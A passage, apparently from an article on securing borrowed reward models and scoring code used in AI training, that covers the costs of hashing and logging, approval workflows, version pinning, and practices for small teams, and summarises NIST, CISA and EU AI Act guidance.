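The controls in the left-hand column of the table are easy to automate and deal mainly with substitution and tampering. Most of the failures that researchers have observed in training came from components published in good faith, and teams depend on the controls in the right-hand column to deal with those. If a team signs and pins a component but doesn't test it, any faults it came with will remain.

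### Cost, speed and small teams

Keeping these records takes little computation or storage. Hashing a 15-gigabyte reward model takes about a minute, and storing it costs well under a dollar a month at ordinary cloud prices. For a run with 64 rollouts in each of 1,000 steps, at about 4 kilobytes per rollout, the complete log is roughly 256 megabytes. The main burden is the reviewer's time, particularly for large environments with many dependencies.

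Researchers may try dozens of scorers and discard nearly all of them, so they don't need full approval for each one. A team can allow quick experiments on isolated machines with no valuable data, and require approval only when somebody intends to keep the trained policy, release it or use its answers as training data. The researcher then has to repeat the successful run with the approved copy of the scorer, which takes some computing time but also shows whether the result can be reproduced.

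A more awkward disadvantage of pinning is that it blocks repairs along with unwanted changes. A team that pins its software has to watch for security notices, such as the one about the configuration flaw in Transformers, and install urgent fixes quickly. It can treat libraries and scorers differently, because a security fix to a loading library should leave the scores unchanged, whereas a new version of a reward model can change what the policy learns. The team can confirm that a library fix hasn't changed the scores by rescoring a few hundred old answers.

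Someone who works alone cannot get separate approval, but can partly make up for this by writing the tests and setting the passing mark before looking at any candidates, or by exchanging reviews with another small group. Choosing a safetensors model that needs no custom code, saving a copy with its hashes, and logging the scores are all manageable for one person. The lowest levels of SLSA are a similar compromise, designed to be easy to reach but offering only modest protection. Public registries could save small teams more work by publishing their test results with the exact version tested.

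### What official guidance asks for

NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI, SP 800-218A, recommends that developers verify the integrity, provenance and security of the reward models, datasets and other AI components they acquire before using them. It also lists reward models among the items to keep in protected storage. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the method to the developer. The general advice on third-party software covers scoring code.

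CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has published two relevant guides with the National Security Agency and foreign partners. The 2024 guide to deploying AI systems advises organisations to inspect imported models in a secure development zone before using them. The 2025 guide on data security recommends hashes, digital signatures and provenance records for training data, which would include the comparisons used to train a reward model. Neither guide deals with reward components separately.

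The EU AI Act is binding, but its requirements are more general. Providers of general-purpose models must document the training process, the main design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". Complete documentation for a model trained by reinforcement learning would have to describe its rewards, but the Act does not mention reward models or require a hash or signature for each component. Providers of the most capable models must also ensure adequate cybersecurity. The voluntary code of practice gives more detail on documentation and security but also has no specific rule for borrowed reward components.

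Many teams that download a reward model fall outside these duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies another company's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A small group that fine-tunes an open model for a few hours falls far below that threshold. It may still have obligations under other parts of the Act if it builds the model into a high-risk product, such as software for screening job applicants.
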